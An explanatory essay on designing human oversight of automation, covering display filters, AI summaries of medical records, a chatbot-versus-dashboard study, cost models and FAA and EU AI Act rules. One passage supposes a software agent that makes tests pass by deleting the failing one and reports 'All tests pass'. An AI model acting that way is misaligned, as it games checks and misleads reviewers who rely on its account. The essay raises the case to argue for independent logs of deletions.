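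Rereading a random sample of cleared scans gives an estimate of the miss rate. If radiologists reread n cleared scans and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

**3 / n**

To show that the software misses fewer than one in 1,000, radiologists would have to reread about 3,000 cleared scans without finding a miss, which would take up some of the time the software saves. Moving the presumed-normal scans to the end of the queue would be closer to dimming data than to deleting it, since a radiologist would still read them eventually.

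The same problem arises with records of what software agents do. These agents are AI programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, changing code and running commands. An agent's log lists every step and can run to thousands of lines. An interface may show a short summary instead, such as "Fixed the login error. All tests pass", and hide the details behind a click or leave them out.

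Suppose the agent got the tests to pass by deleting the one that failed. Both sentences in its account could still be true, and a reviewer who reran the remaining tests would confirm the second. She would find out about the deletion only if she opened the log or had a reason to count the tests.

The method that helped Fox and colleagues' checkers could also help here. Ordinary software, which does not depend on the agent's judgement of what matters, could list every file the agent deleted and every test it changed. The reviewer would then have specific items to look for in the agent's account. Fox and colleagues tested medical notes, though, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work on agent logs.

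### A chatbot and a dashboard for factory managers

A chatbot also selects what its user sees, but the user chooses the questions. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a conventional dashboard of charts and filters. They recruited 134 managers online from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used one of the two interfaces for three tasks of increasing complexity. Both interfaces drew on the same year of simulated factory data, and the chatbot used the language model GPT-4o.

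The first task asked for the day with the lowest consumption. The later ones required managers to combine more pieces of information.

| Task | Accuracy: chatbot | Accuracy: dashboard | Time: chatbot | Time: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Most complex | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

The chatbot clearly saved time on the simplest task. On the other two tasks, the differences in accuracy and time between the interfaces could be due to chance. But the chatbot's accuracy advantage shrank by 11 percentage points from the simplest task to the most complex one, and that change is unlikely to be due to chance.

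This fits the earlier finding that when a question about airspace required information from two databases, pilots did better with everything on one map. A manager comparing machines on a dashboard can look from one chart to another, but with a chatbot she has to think of the right question, ask for each figure, and remember it or scroll back to it.

Managers who used the chatbot reported a lower workload than dashboard users on all three tasks, although the gap more than halved between the first task and the last. They were no more accurate than dashboard users on the most complex task, so a designer who considered only reported workload would have chosen the chatbot for that task without any gain in accuracy.

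Managers were about equally willing to act on information from the chatbot alone or the dashboard alone. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could first verify the information with another tool. Figliè and colleagues asked managers about their intentions and did not measure whether they followed wrong answers. All the managers did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard users may have caught up partly because they had become familiar with the charts.

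### When nobody would read the full record

Often nobody has time to read the full record carefully, although the comparison with summaries so far has mostly assumed that somebody does. Kahl and colleagues cite research showing that medical notes became 60% longer over a decade and that doctors spend a little over five minutes reviewing a patient's chart. The clinicians in the unassisted reviews by Bedi and colleagues took 8.4 seconds per sentence of source text, including marking and editing. At that pace, the record of an average hospital stay in Lin and colleagues' data would take about 80 minutes, so a doctor with five minutes will skim it or not open it.

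Doctors also leave things out of their own notes. Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in some important way. In the larger of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. This is a strict standard, since a good short note may rightly leave out something the patient said, but it would be unfair to apply it only to AI summaries.

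The best evidence in favour of selection by AI comes from a randomised trial at Duke University's health system. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a tool that searches a patient's record, answers questions about it and links each claim to its source. Twenty clinical staff each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion. They did five with the tool and five with the record system alone. Senior doctors graded the results without knowing which method the person had used.

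The tool cut the typical time per task from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes. Completeness was 0.84 points higher on a ten-point scale, and accuracy and relevance were no worse. People therefore seem to have left out more on these tasks when they did the searching themselves.

The staff could still open the record to check the tool's answers, so the trial did not test what happens when they have only a summary. The tool's developers ran the trial, and they did not analyse omissions separately from other errors. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower when they used the tool, although the graders did not. Gao and colleagues suggest that participants were underconfident because people feel less sure of facts they did not find themselves.

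Two other comparisons found that AI summaries can be at least as complete as those by clinicians. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 cases, and one strength of those 25 summaries was that they did not omit important information. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* found that AI drafts needed less editing than doctors' drafts and were at least as complete, but contained more invented statements. The gains could be worth the extra invented statements if the draft links its claims to their sources, because a reader can then check them.

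A summary saves less time when the reader also reads the full record. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, doctors did not answer questions about a patient significantly faster with access to a summary than without it. Some disregarded the summaries entirely after noticing what seemed to be minor inaccuracies. Even so, 87.5% of the doctors said the tool would make them faster in practice.

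None of these studies measured whether an omission changed a patient's treatment. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, a larger registered trial with 284 doctors, may not settle this either, because it is designed to test whether the tool reduces their mental load.

When several people rely on the same summary, they can all miss whatever it omits, a risk that doesn't show up when one doctor is compared with one summary. Suppose five doctors see a patient, and each skims the record and has a 50% chance of noticing an allergy. If their chances are independent, all five miss it about 3% of the time. Now suppose they all read the same summary instead, and it includes the allergy 80% of the time. Each doctor is more likely to learn of the allergy, but all five miss it 20% of the time.

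Real doctors' chances of missing a fact are not fully independent, because an allergy buried in an old note is hard for everyone to find. AI summaries may also vary if the tool writes a new one each time. But the tool that Kahl and colleagues studied used the same instructions for every department, although emergency doctors and family doctors need different facts. The researchers suggest that this contributed to the omissions. A tool like that could leave out the same kind of fact for every doctor who uses it.

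## Choosing between information-level and action-level autonomy

Designers are usually advised that if automation makes mistakes, it should inform people and leave the decision to them. For example, the *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016), a guide to designing systems for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk.

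Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, give a common reason for choosing information-level autonomy. Automation that gathers or analyses data can improve on unaided performance even if it is right only 70% of the time, while automated decisions depend more on people trusting them to the right degree. The experiments on icing and command decisions partly support this, since wrong recommendations often did more harm than wrong information.

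The advice assumes that people can still inspect the raw data, which they cannot do for a track that a filter has hidden.

Some filters are harmless because people could not use the hidden data anyway. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes an airliner that delays its fire bell if an engine catches fire after the aircraft passes the speed at which the pilots must commit to taking off. The bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed. The pilots lose little by hearing it later, and they don't have to ask for it. When a filter hides a drone, the operator could lose much by seeing it late and has to ask to see it.

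### Three designs with invented numbers

Suppose that software makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. The total cost of a design is then

**1,000 × r + 50 × (1 − c) × L**

where r is the cost of the operator's review per decision, c is the share of the software's errors that she catches, and L is the cost of an uncaught error. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Design | Errors caught | Review cost per decision | Total if an uncaught error costs 100 | Total if it costs 20 |
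|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: informs and keeps raw data in view | 60% | 2 | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| B: informs but filters the data | 10% | 1 | 5,500 | 1,900 |
| C: acts unless the operator vetoes | 10% | 0.2 | 4,700 | 1,100 |

If an uncaught error costs 100, design A is the cheapest and design B the most expensive. If it costs 20, design C is the cheapest, because careful review costs more than the errors it prevents. A and C cost the same when an uncaught error costs 72. Design B always costs 800 more than C, because its operators spend more time on review without catching more errors.

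This result depends heavily on the 10% figure. With an error cost of 100, design B would beat C if its operators caught more than 26% of the errors, and it would beat A if they caught more than 40%. They might catch that many if the filter removed clutter that had been hiding other mistakes. Design B also has an advantage that isn't included in the table: its operators choose every response themselves, so they would probably cope better than design C's if the software broke down.

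More reliable software favours automatic action. Cutting errors from 50 to 10 would give the same totals as cutting the cost of each error from 100 to 20. Inagaki describes a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, in which automatic action might have saved lives. The pilots of a Boeing 757 responded to a terrain warning by applying maximum thrust, but they had forgotten to retract the speed brakes. Inagaki argues that software could have retracted them, because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. The software would rarely be wrong, and the pilots had no time to review a suggestion.

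The totals leave out wrong overrides, in which the operator rejects a correct output. These could easily change the ranking, because design A gives the operator the most grounds for disagreeing. If a wrong override also costs 100, and only design A's operators make them, seven wrong overrides among the 950 correct outputs would cancel design A's advantage over C. Real operators could easily make more than seven. In Wright's convoy experiments, people with data about both routes rejected between a quarter and a third of the good suggestions. Even the ideal operator in the two-readings example introduced 36 new errors while correcting 64.

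A wrong override may also do much less harm than an uncaught error. If a wrong override only causes a delay, counted as 10 units of harm, design A could have 70 of them before design C did less harm overall. On a warship, though, wrongly overriding the label "friend" could mean firing at a friendly aircraft.

### Setting a level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a design procedure along with their four-stage model. The designer provisionally chooses how much to automate at each stage, then considers how this would affect operators. *Designing automation for human use* (Parasuraman, 2000) lists four effects to check: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If the effects look bad, the designer changes the level of automation and checks again. A design that passes then has to meet secondary criteria, such as the automation's reliability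 and the risks of a wrong decision or action.

A filter could pass these checks and still be dangerous. It lowers workload, and operators may correctly answer every question about the tracks they can see. They will not look complacent either, because they cannot neglect evidence they are not shown. A designer therefore has to test cases in which the filter hides something important. Ahlstrom's standard requires tests both when the automation works normally and when it fails.

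The procedure does not produce a number, but Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to calculate one for a narrower choice: whether a person or a machine should detect failures. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per check is

**b × m × M + (1 − b) × f × F**

where b is the probability of a failure, m is the share of failures missed, f is the share of normal cases that cause a false alarm, and M and F are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The designer calculates this for the person and for the machine and chooses the lower figure.

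Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, while software misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases. Each miss causes a loss of 1,000, and each false alarm causes a loss of 10.

| How often failures occur | Person's cost per check | Software's cost per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 checks | 2.10 | 1.00 |
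| 1 in 1,000 checks | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The software is better when failures are common. When failures are rare, the person is better, because the software's false alarms outweigh the benefit of missing fewer failures.

The person's miss rate also depends on her display. If a filter raised it from 20% to 60%, her cost in the second row would rise to 0.70, which is higher than the software's. A designer could then conclude that people are bad at the task and automate it fully, even though the filter caused most of the misses. The comparison should therefore include the person's performance with the full display.

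### What a level does not show

Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who developed the coactive design approach, object that levels of automation hide how people and machines depend on each other. A level indicates who carries out a step, but not what each side needs from the other to do its part well. For example, designs A and B have the same level of decision automation because the operator makes every decision in both, but in design B she depends on the software even to know that a track exists.

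Johnson and colleagues would have designers work out what the person and the machine must be able to observe, predict and direct in each other's work on a task. On the ship, the operator would need to be able to see what the filter is hiding, predict when it is likely to be wrong, and make it restore a track. Designers can use this analysis to find the weakness of design B without any numbers, but they still need estimates of error rates and consequences to decide whether fixing it is worth the operator's time.

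Some researchers doubt that designers can make this choice using any general method. Sheridan, who helped create the ten-level scale, has argued that a science of dividing work between people and automation may be unachievable. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as expecting design to depend mostly on experience, art and trial and error. Jamieson and Skraaning write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models were of little help in predicting performance. If they are right, calculations like these mainly help designers find out which quantities to measure in a prototype.

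### Displays that adapt to the operator's trust

Software could also vary how much data it shows, depending on how much the operator seems to trust it. Akash and colleagues tested this in an online game in which people searched buildings for gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added a 20-second penalty.

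The simplest display gave the robot's report and recommendation. The next added the level of danger the robot's sensor had detected, and the fullest also showed seven thermal images from inside the building. The software estimated people's trust from whether they followed the advice and their workload from how quickly they responded, then chose a display for the next building. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people and tested the adaptive displays on another 197.

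Always showing the images led to the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive displays were a compromise, falling between the fullest and simplest displays in both speed and accuracy.

The penalties help explain why the images mattered. Gunmen were present in half the buildings, so when the robot recommended light armour there was still a 30% chance of meeting them. Following that advice took 9 seconds on average (3 + 0.3 × 20), compared with 7 seconds in heavy armour. Someone who knew the robot's reliability and had no other information should therefore have worn heavy armour every time. Participants needed more evidence to justify the risk of light armour, and they did not know how often the robot failed.

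When Akash and colleagues gave accuracy a high priority, their software showed the images to people whose trust seemed very high, to stop them from trusting the robot too much. This is safer than the scheme by Vinod and colleagues, which gives trusting operators less data. But Akash and colleagues estimate trust crudely. In their fitted model, people with high trust agree with the robot about 98% of the time and people with low trust almost never do. The software therefore can't easily distinguish someone who studies the images and agrees because the robot is right from someone who agrees without looking.

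Changing the display during a mission could cause other problems. Akash and colleagues fitted their model to people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission, so it does not capture the effect of sudden changes. An operator may not know whether a reading is missing because nothing happened or because the software removed it as unnecessary. Readings that come and go also make it harder to build the mental picture that Bainbridge considered essential for taking over from automation. If the software being supervised also controls the display, a single fault could cause a wrong decision and hide the evidence of it. Changing which data are emphasized, while keeping all of them available, would avoid some of these risks.

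### What official rules require

The FAA standard comes close to requiring access to raw data. When a decision aid uses processed data, the source data "should be either visible or accessible for verification", although data that are not critical for operation can be shown only on request. The system should also indicate when data are missing or incomplete. Information from the automation and from other sources should be equally prominent, so that users can look for evidence both for and against the software.

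These rules do not rule out design B. They use "should", while the standard uses "shall" for stricter requirements, such as making automation failures obvious. The rule on source data applies to decision aids, and the standard covers filtering separately, as a form of information automation. A designer could also justify a filter by citing the standard's advice that decision aids show only essential information.

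In the 2003 edition of its Human Factors Design Standard, the FAA suggested giving users access to the raw data as one way to let them monitor automation. The same rule in the 2016 edition omits this suggestion. The 2003 edition also required displays to support situation awareness "at all times", while the 2016 edition requires them to do so "without being cluttered". The rule on source data stayed the same, and Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz kept it in their draft revision in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (2021).

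That draft also says that a decision aid should offer a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable. Cardosi and colleagues cite research in which alerts that were at least 70–75% accurate were more useful than none. But a fixed threshold does not account for the consequences of errors. In the armour game, a recommendation of light armour is worth following without other evidence only if it is more than 80% reliable, and in the icing experiment the break-even point was about 83%.

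Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some tools for hiring and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article does not explicitly require raw data to be visible, but a hiring tool that shows only a shortlist would be hard to reconcile with it, because an overseer who never sees the rejected applicants cannot notice that the tool wrongly rejected one.

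The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the display on our operator's ship.

Designers can still apply the reasoning behind such rules. If, when the stakes are high, automation should do no more than suggest an option, then it should not permanently hide a track that might be a drone.

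### Making a filter safer

Dimming items instead of hiding them is the simplest remedy if the screen has room. In the cost example, suppose that design B did this and that review still cost 1 per decision. With an error cost of 100, design B would cost less overall than automatic action once operators caught more than 26% of the errors. Dimming is less useful for an agent's log with thousands of lines, because few people will read the dimmed lines.

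With a visible count of hidden items, such as "200 tracks hidden", the operator at least knows that there is something to recall. If birds come and go independently and the filter hides 200 on average, the count will typically vary by about 14 from one moment to the next. That variation would usually mask a single drone, though not a swarm of 40. A count of hidden tracks that are approaching the ship would be more useful, because the normal number would be smaller and a change would matter more.

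Random audits of hidden tracks measure how often the filter is wrong, but they do little to protect the ship. If auditors check 1% of hidden tracks, they will find only about 1% of the hidden drones. By the 3/n rule, they would also have to check 300,000 hidden tracks without finding a drone to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 is a drone.

Testers can check the filter more quickly by feeding it recordings of known drones. If they try 60 recordings and it lets them all through, they can be 95% confident that it hides fewer than 5% of similar drones. This result is weak evidence about drones that behave differently from the recorded ones, so random audits are still useful for finding mistakes nobody thought to test for. Audits also give operators practice at telling birds from drones, which they would need to do if the filter broke down.

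An independent sensor can protect the ship even if the operator does not look for hidden tracks. Suppose the filter hides 5% of drones, and a camera restores any hidden track that does not look like a bird. If the camera recognises 80% of drones and its errors are independent of the filter's, only 1% of drones stay hidden. If it also mistakes 2% of birds for drones, it will restore about four of the 200 hidden birds, which adds little clutter. But if the filter's errors all occur in heavy rain, when the camera cannot see, the full 5% stay hidden. Designers should therefore test the camera in the conditions where the filter fails before relying on it.
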